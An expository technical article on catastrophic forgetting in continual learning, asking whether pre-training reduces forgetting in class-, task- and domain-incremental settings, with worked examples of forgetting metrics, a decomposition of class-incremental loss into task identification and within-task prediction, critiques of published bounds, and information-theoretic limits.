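# Does pre-training reduce catastrophic forgetting in class-, task- and domain-incremental learning? Theory and evidence

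## Catastrophic forgetting, pre-training and the three incremental settings

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when it trains on later ones. For example, a network that learns to tell birds apart and then trains only on pictures of cars will usually become bad at recognizing birds. The field that studies this problem is called continual learning. Much of its early work used networks that started from random weights. Researchers now often start from a pre-trained model, which has already been trained on a large general dataset, but they disagree about how much pre-training protects the earlier tasks. The answer may also depend on whether the job, the kind of input or the set of classes changes from one task to the next.

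The severity of the problem came as a surprise. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that the changes do not cancel out. They taught a small network the addition sums involving one, then the sums involving two, and it forgot the first set. Roger Ratcliff soon found the same in networks of other sizes and types, according to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The forgetting is called "catastrophic" because McCloskey and Cohen noted that the networks forgot far more than people do.

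### Why training on new data damages old tasks

Catastrophic forgetting comes from training on tasks one after the other with an algorithm that uses only the current data. The network usually has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn both if training mixes their examples.

Training adjusts the network's parameters (its weights) to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the current examples rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Once the data for task A are gone, A's loss plays no part in the calculation. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) sets out the first-order effect. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two tasks and η for the step size. One step on task B then changes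 the loss on task A by about

ΔL_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B).

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and task A also improves, but if they conflict, task A gets worse.

This formula has little to say about a network that has just finished learning A, though. Such a network sits near the bottom of A's loss, where g_A is close to zero. The damage then comes from curvature, that is, from how steeply A's loss climbs as the parameters move away from the bottom. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives the exact amount for a simple case: a fixed feature extractor φ turns each input into a list of numbers, a single trainable linear layer sits on top, and that layer can fit task A perfectly under squared error. If learning B changes the layer's weights by Δ, the forgetting of A is

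ΔL_A = ½ Δᵀ Σ_A Δ,

where Σ_A is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over A's inputs and so describes which features are active in task A.

Suppose there are two features, and every input of task A has the feature values (1, 0). A weight change of (0.2, 3) then raises the loss on A by only ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, because the large change falls on a feature that is always zero in A. A change of (3, 0.2) raises it by ½ × 3² = 4.5. So if A and B rely on separate features, the network can learn B without raising the loss on A. If they share a feature and need different weights on it, no single layer can fit both, and some loss is unavoidable. Fixing the features therefore does not by itself prevent forgetting, because learning B can still change the top layer's weights on features that A uses.

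When the whole network is trained, its features move as well. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) treats each feature as a direction in the network's internal activity, which later training can rotate or shrink. Either change may make the feature overlap with others or fade until later layers cannot recover it. In a milder case, the feature remains intact but later layers read it in the wrong place, and realigning them restores the lost performance. In the paper's toy model, forgetting is again mildest when two tasks use disjoint features, and worst when they share features but give them opposite roles. Even with disjoint features, weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks all weights, can wear away features that the new task doesn't use.

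### Pre-training, fine-tuning and two common remedies

A pre-trained model has a backbone, which turns an input into features, and a head, the final layer, which turns features into labels. Pre-training may use labelled images, or it may be self-supervised, with targets that come from the data itself, as when a language model learns to predict the next word. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Sequential fine-tuning repeats this for one task after another, without protecting what the model learned from earlier ones. Parameter-efficient tuning instead freezes the backbone and trains a few added parameters.

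Replay is the most direct remedy. The developer keeps some examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training, so that the loss is the sum of a term for the current task and a term for the old examples. The gradient then includes information about the earlier tasks as well as the current one. Replay requires storage and extra computation, and sometimes the old data are not available. Anyone who fine-tunes a large model that someone else pre-trained usually lacks the pre-training data.

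Language models offer a way around this because they can generate text that resembles their own training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model, with two million parameters, on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, the model lost each earlier skill as it learned the next. The forgetting disappeared when they froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it, and trained on those as well. However, the tasks were synthetic and the model had plenty of spare capacity, and the researchers also found that a model trained close to saturation has to give up some of what it has learned to learn more.

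Other remedies store no examples and instead restrain the weights. The best known is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They compare it to a set of springs that hold each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered more for the old task. While the network learns task B, it minimises

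L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_{A,i})².

Here θ*_{A,i} is the value of weight i after task A, λ sets how much the old task counts, and F_i is the Fisher information of weight i, which measures how much the network's output would change if that weight changed slightly. In Störk's linear case with squared error, assuming Gaussian noise of unit variance, F_i is the i-th diagonal entry of Σ_A. The penalty is then an estimate of the forgetting that leaves out correlations between features.

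Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits under a series of different pixel scramblings. When the penalty for changing a weight was equally strong for every weight, the network kept more of the first task but could not learn the second properly. When the Fisher information set the strength for each weight, the network remembered the first task and learned the second. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) measured the penalty's benefit on a sequence of five digit pairs, with no pre-training. Final accuracy was 85.4% without the penalty and 99.1% with it. On a harder sequence of small colour photographs, the penalty raised accuracy from 69.5% to 84.9%. In both cases, however, the network was told at test time which task each image came from, which makes the problem much easier.

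### One dataset cut three ways

van de Ven and Tolias (2018), in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, pointed out that one and the same sequence of training data can pose three different problems, depending on the question at test time. Their example uses MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Split the ten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and train on one pair after another. Then show the network a 7.

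| Setting | What the model receives at test time | Question | Labels to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The image and its pair | "Here is the pair 6 and 7: first or second?" | Two; each new task brings its own two |
| Domain-incremental | The image only | "Odd or even?" | The same two throughout |
| Class-incremental | The image only | "Which digit?" | Two after the first pair, ten after the fifth |

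In task-incremental learning, the model is always given the task each input belongs to. Each task can therefore have its own head, or even its own network, and using a separate network for every task prevents forgetting entirely. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) argue that separate networks are therefore the proper baseline. A method for this setting is worthwhile only if it outperforms separate networks with the same number of parameters by transferring useful knowledge between tasks.

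In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same while the kind of input changes. The model does not know which domain an input comes from, and does not strictly need to. For example, if it learns to classify digits as odd or even from one pair of digits at a time, a 7 is odd whichever pair it came from. A more natural example is a driving system that learns in sunshine and later in snow. It has to decide when to brake for a pedestrian, and the possible answers are the same in both conditions. The model can still use separate parameters for each domain, but only if it first identifies the domain.

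Class-incremental learning adds new classes over time, and the model must choose among all the classes seen so far without being told the task. For example, a network might learn to tell the digit 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3. Even if it forgets nothing about either pair, it might have no reliable way to tell a 1 from a 2, because it never saw them together. It therefore has to identify the task, at least implicitly, as well as choose within it.

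*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case in which a task contains only one class, so revealing the task reveals the answer. The paper calls a test "multi-head" if the task is given and "single-head" if it is withheld, and both terms are still common. Clear boundaries between tasks during training do not determine which setting applies, because the settings are defined by the test. Real problems can also mix these settings. The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* describes digits that arrive in new classes and at new angles, where the model might have to name the digit but not the rotation.

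### Final average accuracy and the forgetting measure

To see how much a model has lost, researchers test it on every task so far after each stage of training. Suppose a model learns three tasks, with these accuracies in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 70 | 88 | – |
| After task 3 | 60 | 75 | 86 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row: (60 + 75 + 86) / 3 = 73.7.

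The forgetting measure introduced by Chaudhry and colleagues subtracts each earlier task's final accuracy from its best accuracy at any previous stage, then averages the drops. Task 1 fell from 90 to 60 and task 2 from 88 to 75, so the measure is (30 + 13) / 2 = 21.5 percentage points. The average excludes task 3 because no task came after it. Using the best accuracy instead of the first matters when later training helps an old task before harming it. If task 1 had gone from 70 to 80 to 60 to 50 over four stages, its drop would be 30 points, but only 20 if measured from its first score.

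The forgetting measure and average accuracy are each of little use alone. A model that learns nothing and guesses between two labels in every task has 50% accuracy at every stage, so its forgetting measure is zero. A model that learns task 1 to 90% and then freezes also scores zero, with a final average of (90 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 63.3% if it guesses on the other two tasks. The model in the table forgets a good deal but still has a higher final average than both. Average accuracy, in turn, doesn't distinguish forgetting a task from failing to learn one. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* compares a model that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second with one that scores 100% and 0%. Both average 50%, but the first model has forgotten its first task, while the other has failed to learn its second.

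Plasticity is the ability to learn new tasks well. Chaudhry and colleagues measure the lack of it, which they call intransigence, by training a reference model on all the data at once and comparing its score on the newest task with that of the incrementally trained model. If the reference model scored 92% on task 3 in the example, intransigence would be 6 points.

Pre-training makes these figures especially easy to misread. If a pre-trained model scored exactly 5 points higher than the model above in every cell of the table, its final average would rise to 78.7, which looks like an improvement in continual learning. But its forgetting measure would still be 21.5, because its accuracy would drop by the same amount from a higher starting point. A claim that pre-training reduces forgetting needs evidence that the drops shrink and that the model is still learning.

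In class-incremental learning, the test also gets harder as classes accumulate. A network choosing between the digits 0 and 1 has one possible wrong answer, but after five pairs of digits it has nine. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that the forgetting measure therefore counts confusion among similar classes as forgetting, even when the model has lost nothing it had learned. This objection seems right, so forgetting scores from class-incremental and task-incremental tests are not directly comparable.

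### Earlier tasks and pre-trained knowledge

Both metrics cover only what a model learns from task 1 onward, but later training can also damage the general knowledge it gained in pre-training. In *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) call the loss of general knowledge during specialisation "vertical" forgetting and the loss of earlier tasks in a sequence "horizontal" forgetting. For example, a language model fine-tuned on cardiology notes might get worse at general reasoning (vertical), and fine-tuning it next on oncology notes might make it worse at cardiology (horizontal). A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a result for one is not enough to draw a conclusion about the other. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025), for instance, tests its method separately for each.

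Pre-trained knowledge is also harder to measure, because no single task's accuracy captures it. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object to averages because, they argue, remembering one fact does not make up for losing another. They compare answers question by question and count those that were right before further training and wrong afterwards. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others, which the average would not show. They also correct for lucky guesses. With four options per question, their formula attributes about 1.3 of those ten losses to chance. They caution that a model that now answers a question wrongly may still have the knowledge but no longer produce it when asked.

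The two kinds of forgetting are connected, because the data used in pre-training can affect how well a model retains what it learns later. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines OLMo-2-7B, an openly available language model, after pre-training and instruction training. Further training on chemistry text reduced performance least on the instruction examples that the model could already predict well after pre-training. This is a correlation across examples, but the paper's main experiments, which varied how much of the later material was mixed into pre-training, support the same conclusion.

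### Four views of pre-training

The idea that pre-training might prevent forgetting predates large models. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a summary of work from 1993, describes Phil Hetherington's proposal to first train a network on a large set of items similar to those it will later learn in sequence. There are now four competing views on whether pre-training reduces forgetting.

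Some researchers think pre-trained weights themselves resist forgetting, because a model with good general features needs to change little for each new task. Others credit the features rather than any resistance to change, and so prefer to freeze the backbone and train only a simple classifier on top. A third group thinks tasks interfere whenever they share trainable parameters, so each task should have its own, and the system should explicitly identify which task an input belongs to. The most pessimistic view is that further training still erases what a model learned earlier, and that pre-training mainly increases the amount it can forget.

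## Splitting the error into within-task prediction and task identification

A class-incremental model can misjudge which task an input belongs to, or pick the wrong class within the right task. The four views of pre-training differ partly over which error matters more. In *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022) showed how to measure the two separately using only elementary probability.

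Take the five pairs of digits again, and suppose that a model which has learned all five receives a picture of a 7. It assigns a probability of 0.76 to the digit 7, 0.04 to 6, 0.12 to 1 and 0.08 to 8. The pair 6 and 7 therefore has 0.80 in total, and within that pair the 7 has 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. Multiplying the two gives back the original figure:

P(7) = P(pair 6–7) × P(7 given pair 6–7) = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

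The 0.80 measures task identification and the 0.95 measures within-task prediction. The general rule adds up such products over all the tasks:

P(answer) = Σ_k P(task k) × P(answer given task k).

Kim and colleagues assume that every input belongs to exactly one task and to exactly one class within it. In class-incremental learning, only one pair of digits contains a 7, so the terms for the other pairs are zero and the sum reduces to a single product.

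The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which for a single input is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Its unit is the nat. A model that is certain and right has a loss of zero, and a coin flip between two answers costs 0.693 nats. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the class-incremental loss is exactly the identification loss plus the within-task loss:

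H_class = H_task + H_within = 0.223 + 0.051 = 0.274 nats.

### One model under three tests

The same ten probabilities give a different loss in each setting.

| Setting | Probability of the right answer | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Domain-incremental | 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88 | 0.128 |
| Class-incremental | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.274 |

In task-incremental learning, the model is told the pair at test time, so the identification loss disappears and only the 0.051 remains. In domain-incremental learning, the model predicts whether the digit is odd or even. Every pair contains an odd digit, so the sum over pairs no longer reduces to one product. The model put 0.20 of its probability on other pairs, including 0.12 on the digit 1. Because 1 is also odd, mistaking the 7 for a 1 still gives the right label. The other pairs' predictors therefore give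 the right label an average probability of 0.12/0.20 = 0.6.

In class-incremental learning, the class probability is the product of the identification and within-task probabilities, so it cannot exceed either one. Kim and colleagues use this to prove a converse result, that if the class-incremental loss is at most η, then the identification and within-task losses are each at most η. For example, if the identification probability is 0.80, the class probability is at most 0.80, however well the model separates a 6 from a 7. Good class-incremental learning therefore requires both good identification and good within-task prediction, and the two together are sufficient.

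Most experiments report accuracy instead of cross-entropy, and the two are only loosely related. A model picks the wrong class only if the right class has at most half the probability, so each wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.693 nats. An average loss of 0.274 therefore allows at most 0.274 / 0.693, or about 40%, wrong answers, though the actual error rate may be far lower.

The split also depends on how the classes are grouped into tasks. If the 7 had shared a task with the 8 instead of the 6, the same probabilities would give 0.84 for task identification and 0.905 for within-task prediction. The losses would be 0.174 and 0.100, which still add up to 0.274. With one class per task, the within-task loss is always zero, so all the loss comes from identification. Whether identification is the bottleneck therefore depends on the grouping. The grouping can also accommodate a class that reappears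 in a later batch. If a first batch contains dogs, cats and tigers and a second contains dogs, computers and cars, Kim and colleagues define the second task as computers and cars, and treat the new dogs as late data for the first.

### How forgetting enters the sum

The decomposition applies to a trained model regardless of how it was trained, and it has no term for forgetting. But we can apply it just after the model learns a task and again at the end of the sequence. The rise in the class-incremental loss on that task then equals the rise in its within-task loss plus the rise in its identification loss.

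Suppose the model learned the pair 6 and 7 first. There was then no other pair to confuse it with, so a within-task probability of 0.95 meant a class-incremental loss of 0.051. If the model ends up with the probabilities above, its loss on the 7 has risen by 0.223. All of the rise comes from task identification, because the model still separates 6 from 7 exactly as well as before. A task-incremental test would show no forgetting, even though the probability in a class-incremental test would fall from 0.95 to 0.76. Pre-training could therefore preserve within-task prediction perfectly and still leave a large class-incremental forgetting score.

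Kim and colleagues' experiments, which used no pre-training, show the same pattern. They split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, into ten tasks. HAT, one of the methods they tested, masks off the parts of the network that earlier tasks rely on, so it forgets almost nothing within a task. It reached 84.0% accuracy when given the task for each test image, but only 41.1% without it. If the two kinds of error are roughly independent, HAT identified the right task about half the time (41.1 / 84.0 = 49%).

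### Task identification as out-of-distribution detection

Identification is hard because the model learns each task without data from the others. Kim and colleagues connect it to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognizing when an input is unlike anything in a given training set. If each task has a detector that outputs the probability that an input belongs to that task, dividing each output by the sum of all the outputs turns the detectors into a task identifier.

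Suppose every detector has a loss of at most 0.05. The detector for the true task then outputs at least e^(−0.05) = 0.951, and each of the others outputs at most 1 − 0.951 = 0.049. With ten tasks, the nine wrong outputs add up to 0.439 at worst. The true task gets 0.951 / (0.951 + 0.439) = 0.684 of the total, which is a loss of 0.38 nats. The published bound is a little looser. If the detector for task k has a loss of at most δ_k, and δ is the limit for the true task, then

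H_task ≤ e^δ × Σ_k (1 − e^(−δ_k)),

which comes to about 0.51 nats in this example. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *HiDe-PET*, leave the true task's own detector out of the sum, which lowers the figure to 0.46.

All of these figures grow with the number of tasks. With a hundred tasks and the same detectors, the true task could receive only 16% of the total. The published bound would be 5.1 nats, which is worse than the 4.6 nats from guessing uniformly among the hundred tasks. To guarantee the true task 95% of the total, each detector would need a loss below about 0.006 with ten tasks and below about 0.0005 with a hundred. This worst case is pessimistic because it requires the detector for every wrong task to err on the same input. Still, it qualifies the statement by Kim and colleagues that identification and detection are equivalent up to a constant factor, because the equivalence is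 with the sum of the detectors' losses, which gains a term with every task.

Conversely, a task identifier can serve as a detector for each task, with a loss no greater than the identifier's own. If it gives the true task a probability of 0.80, it can give any other task at most 0.20.

These detectors only have to tell learned tasks apart. *Open-World Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to inputs that belong to none of these tasks, such as a letter of the alphabet in the digit example. It adds an imaginary extra task, weighted by the product of the detectors' probabilities that the input does not belong to their tasks. For ten detectors with a loss of 0.05, the bound then rises to about 0.80 nats. Standard class-incremental tests do not require the model to recognise outside inputs, because every test input comes from a learned task.

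To test whether better detection helps, Kim and colleagues replaced HAT's training procedure with CSI, a detection method that uses rotated copies of the training images as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. On the ten-task version of CIFAR-100, class-incremental accuracy, measured without telling the model the task, rose from 41.1% to 63.3%. Accuracy when the model was told the task also rose, from 84.0% to 92.0%, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better detection. But most of the improvement seems to come from task identification, because if identification had stayed at 49%, the within-task gain would have raised class-incremental accuracy to only about 45%.

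They also applied ODIN, a lighter method that adjusts a network's inputs and outputs after training, to nine continual learning methods on the same tasks. Detection and class-incremental accuracy moved in the same direction in eight of the nine. The exception was LwF, whose accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8% although its detection score fell slightly. Kim and colleagues attribute this to LwF's strong bias towards recent tasks, which ODIN happened to correct. The detection score rates each task's detector separately, so it does not reflect this kind of bias. Detectors that each rank inputs well can still fail as a group if their outputs are on different scales.

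This account suggests that replay also works because the stored examples give the network inputs that don't belong to the new task while it is learning that task. Penalties on weight changes, such as elastic weight consolidation, help preserve performance on old tasks but provide no such examples. Replay helps less with the earliest tasks, because the network learned them before it had seen any data from later ones.

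Broad features might also help. A network trained only to separate 6 from 7 could do so by checking for a closed loop. It would then mistake an 8 for a 6 and a 1 for a 7, because it had never learned the features that distinguish those digits. Kim and colleagues take up an earlier proposal that a continual learner should extract as many features as it can from each task. Later tasks would then need fewer weight changes, and the detectors would have more features to use. Pre-training on a large dataset is an obvious source of such features, so it could plausibly lower both losses. This is a hypothesis about features and does not follow from the decomposition.

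### Whether class-incremental learning is learnable

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their theory specifies what a good class-incremental model must achieve but not how to achieve it. A follow-up paper, *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), points out that the 2022 paper also had not shown that class-incremental learning is learnable. A problem is learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as the amount of data grows.

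They first prove that learning each task well on its own is not enough. For example, suppose we add 100 to an accurate model's scores for the digits 8 and 9. The ranking within each task's pair of digits stays the same, so the model is as accurate as before on each task alone. But when it has to choose among all ten digits, it will call everything an 8 or a 9.

Their argument that class-incremental learning is nevertheless learnable rests on two assumptions. The first is that out-of-distribution detection is learnable, which they take from earlier work. The second is that learning a new task does not damage earlier ones, which they justify by pointing to methods such as HAT. These assumptions suit their purpose, but the result cannot help us decide whether pre-training reduces forgetting, because they assume that something else has already prevented forgetting.

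### Adding pre-training to the theorems

The 2022 theory does not include pre-training. The closest evidence in its experiments is a remark about PASS, a method whose original version first trains on half of the classes. On the ten-task version of CIFAR-100, PASS reached 50.1% accuracy with this initial training and 33.0% without it. The initial training differs from pre-training on a large general dataset, and it also leaves fewer classes to learn in sequence. The two overall accuracies also don't separate gains in task identification from gains in within-task prediction.

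Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Decomposition of Prompt-Based Continual Learning*, condition every probability on the pre-trained weights, θ, to bring pre-training into the theory. They also add a third quantity, task-adaptive prediction, which is a single prediction over all the classes seen so far, made without first choosing a task. Let δ, ε and η be upper limits on the average loss in within-task prediction, task identification and task-adaptive prediction, and let t be the number of tasks. The table gives their limit on the overall loss in each setting and compares it with the picture of the 7, where t = 5, δ = 0.051, ε = 0.223 and η is the loss of the ordinary prediction over all the labels.

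| Setting | Published limit | Limit for the 7 (nats) | Actual loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | δ | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Domain-incremental | max(δ + ε + log t, η) | 1.884 | 0.128 |
| Class-incremental | max(δ + ε, η) | 0.274 | 0.274 |

They also prove converses. If the overall loss in class-incremental or domain-incremental learning is at most ξ, there exist a within-task predictor, a task identifier and a task-adaptive predictor that each have a loss of at most ξ. In task-incremental learning, the converse covers only the within-task predictor. Wang and colleagues repeat all these results in their 2024 paper, with new numbering.

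The limits are valid, but they are not evidence that pre-training helps. The δ + ε in the class-incremental row is the 2022 identity with θ added to each condition. The proofs use no property that distinguishes pre-trained weights from random ones, so they still hold if random weights replace θ. The theorems would also hold for pre-training that made all three losses worse.

Wang and colleagues give a practical argument for the role of θ. Random weights carry no information, so training has to change them a lot, whereas good pre-trained weights are already close to a solution and can stay frozen. This is a sensible reason to build a system around frozen weights, but it is a premise about pre-training that the theorems don't establish. They also describe how pre-training could lower the identification loss. With adequate pre-training, the features of each class tend to form a single cluster,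 so a system can store the cluster's centre and spread and use them to generate artificial examples when the original images are gone. Whether this works depends on the pre-trained model. In their tests, features from self-supervised pre-training were much worse for identifying tasks than those from supervised pre-training.

### Task-adaptive prediction and separate heads

Wang and colleagues regard task-adaptive prediction as the requirement that pre-training adds. They argue that it equals the product of task identification and within-task prediction in a network trained from scratch, but differs from that product in a pre-trained one.

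This cannot be right as a statement about probability. When no two tasks share a class, "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is from the pair 6–7, and is the 7 of that pair" describe the same event, so any single probability model gives them the same probability, whatever its weights are and wherever they came from. For the digit model, both calculations gave 0.76.

The two differ because their system computes them with separate heads. An auxiliary head identifies the task from the frozen backbone's ordinary features. The system then adds that task's prompt, a short list of trained vectors that changes the backbone's features, and a second head uses the changed features. The two heads can therefore disagree, and the appendix to the 2023 paper gives essentially this explanation. The third term comes from using separate heads rather than from pre-training, because a developer could attach two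 such heads to a network trained from scratch, or a single head to a pre-trained one.

Separate heads matter in practice. If the wrong prompt alters the features only slightly, a head that covers all the classes may still predict the right class. Wang and colleagues found that a system had considerable accuracy even though it chose the right task's prompt less than 40% of the time. This is consistent with the rule that task identification caps class-incremental performance, because summing the final head's probabilities over each task's classes gives task probabilities that can be much better than the prompt selector's.

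However, the theorem does not show that adding task-adaptive prediction improves anything. It defines the overall loss as the larger of two losses, one for the product and one for task-adaptive prediction, so adding the second can never lower the overall loss. Suppose the product gives the right class a probability of 0.76 and the head over all classes gives it 0.85. The losses are 0.274 and 0.163, so the theorem's overall loss is 0.274, even though a system that used the head over all classes would have a loss of only 0.163. When Wang and colleagues argue that task-adaptive prediction helps, they instead take the larger of the two probabilities, which corresponds to the smaller loss. A real system would have to work out which prediction was better without knowing the right class.

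### The domain-incremental limit

For the picture of the 7, the domain-incremental limit is 1.884 nats, while the actual loss is 0.128. Assigning equal probability to odd and even gives a loss of only 0.693, so the limit does not guarantee that the model beats guessing. This is true even with just two domains and perfect components (δ, ε and η all zero), because the limit is then log 2, the same loss as guessing.

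The trouble is the log t, which comes from a sign error. Write a_i for the product P(domain i) × P(label given domain i), so that the probability of the right label is the sum of the a_i. The proof introduces weights γ_i that add up to 1 and applies Jensen's inequality, which relates the logarithm of an average to the average of the logarithms:

−log Σ_i a_i ≤ −Σ_i γ_i log(a_i / γ_i) = Σ_i γ_i H_within,i + H_domain + Σ_i γ_i log γ_i.

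Here H_domain = −Σ_i γ_i log P(domain i) is the identification loss. The last term equals −H(γ), where H(γ) is the entropy of the weights and lies between 0 and log t. The proof in the 2023 paper has +H(γ) instead and replaces it with its maximum, log t. With the correct sign, the term is never positive, so it can be dropped from the upper bound, which leaves δ + ε. The appendix to the 2024 paper repeats the sign error and keeps the log t.

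We can show this more quickly by noting that every product a_i is nonnegative, so their sum is at least the product for the true domain. The domain-incremental loss is therefore at most the true domain's within-task loss plus its identification loss.

The theorem is still true, because a loose upper bound is still valid, but it is misleading about which settings are harder. The log t term makes domain-incremental learning seem harder than class-incremental learning, and harder still with every new domain. Removing the term reverses the order. Given the same predictors and the same identification, the domain-incremental loss is never higher than the class-incremental loss. It can be lower than the task-incremental loss if the other domains' predictors are better than the true domain's.

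The domain-incremental converse has a deeper problem, which is that the identifier it guarantees need not be part of the model. Suppose that every pair's predictor is certain that the 7 is odd. However the model divides its probability among the five pairs, the sum is then 1 and the loss is zero. The model could guess the pair blindly, giving each a probability of one fifth, for an identification loss of 1.61 nats. Yet the converse implies that an identifier with zero loss exists. The proof constructs one by assigning the label's whole probability to one domain and treating that domain as the correct one. If the domains do not overlap, a rule that sorts inputs correctly always exists mathematically, but the model in this example does not need one to predict the label.

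Identification matters in domain-incremental learning only to the extent that the domains' predictors disagree. If the other pairs' predictors gave "odd" a probability of only 0.05, the total would be 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77, and the loss would be 0.261 nats, almost as high as in class-incremental learning. Pre-training could therefore help in domain-incremental learning by supplying features that let one rule work in every domain, a benefit that has no counterpart when the classes change.

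## Information-theoretic limits on memory and task identification

Splitting the loss into task identification and within-task prediction shows how errors add up, and information theory can supply lower bounds on each part. Entropy measures the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. For ten equally likely tasks, the entropy is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The mutual information between two quantities is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a model's features carry 2.5 bits of information about the task, 0.82 bits of uncertainty remain when only the features are known.

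### A minimum error rate for task identification

Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, converts leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) presents it as a limit on any choice among several hypotheses, which here are the tasks. Let T be the task, Z the features, M the number of tasks and p the share of wrong guesses. Then

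H(T | Z) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(M − 1).

The left side is the uncertainty about the task that remains once the features are known. On the right, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is correct. The last term covers the case where the guess is wrong, which leaves M − 1 possible tasks.

With ten tasks and features that carry 2.5 bits, the left side is 0.82. An error rate of 5% would make the right side only 0.44, which is too small. The two sides are equal at an error rate of about 10.6%, so at least that share of guesses must be wrong. The formula doesn't depend on the classifier, so the limit holds for any classifier that uses only these features. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call results of this kind "algorithm-independent".

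In class-incremental learning, at least 10.6% of the final answers would therefore be wrong even with perfect within-task prediction. The limit does not imply such a minimum error rate in task- or domain-incremental learning.

The actual error can be much higher than the minimum. Suppose the features reveal the task exactly for 18% of images and leave two equally likely candidates for the other 82%. The features still carry 2.5 bits about the task, but the best possible classifier is wrong 41% of the time.

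Pre-training can lower the minimum error in task identification by changing how much information the features carry about the task. For ten equally likely tasks, Fano's inequality puts this minimum at 90% when the features carry no information and 3.4% when they carry 3 bits. Features computed from an image cannot carry more information about the task than the image itself does. Once the backbone is frozen, training the head cannot lower the minimum.

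The main advantage of pre-trained features is probably that they tend to make classes easier to separate. Fano's inequality does not account for this either, because it uses mutual information, which does not measure how easy classes are to separate. For example, a network with random weights can map every image to different features. It then loses no information, and the minimum error given by Fano's inequality is as low as for the raw images. A simple classifier may still do badly with those features because the information is hard to extract.

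The 2.5 bits is also hard to measure in practice, because real features have hundreds of dimensions. Applied in reverse, the inequality gives a lower bound from a classifier's accuracy. If a classifier picks the right task out of ten half the time, its features carry at least 0.74 bits of information about the task, but they may carry more.

### The memory a continual learner needs

Fano's inequality limits errors for a fixed set of features but does not bound forgetting. In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) study how many bits a learner must keep between tasks. The learner sees each task once, in order, and can draw unlimited examples from it. At the end, it must produce a single rule that labels inputs 0 or 1 with error at most ε on every task. This setting is closest to domain-incremental learning because the labels stay the same and the rule is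 not given the task's identity.

They prove that, for some families of possible rules, any such learner over k + 1 tasks needs memory of at least the order of

k × d × b / ε bits.

Here b is the number of bits needed to store one input, and d measures the richness of the family, whose VC dimension (the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way) is 2d. Doubling the number of tasks therefore doubles the memory needed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the memory needed per task doesn't fall as tasks are added, and that a learner essentially needs a new device for each one.

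A simplified version of their proof shows why. Each of the first k tasks presents a few inputs, all labelled 1. The last task presents many inputs labelled 0, drawn from the same region as one of the earlier tasks. The final rule must label most of that region 0 while still labelling the few inputs from the earlier task 1. The learner could not have known which earlier task would matter, so it must either have kept information about all of them or store a detailed description of the last task, which takes just as much memory.

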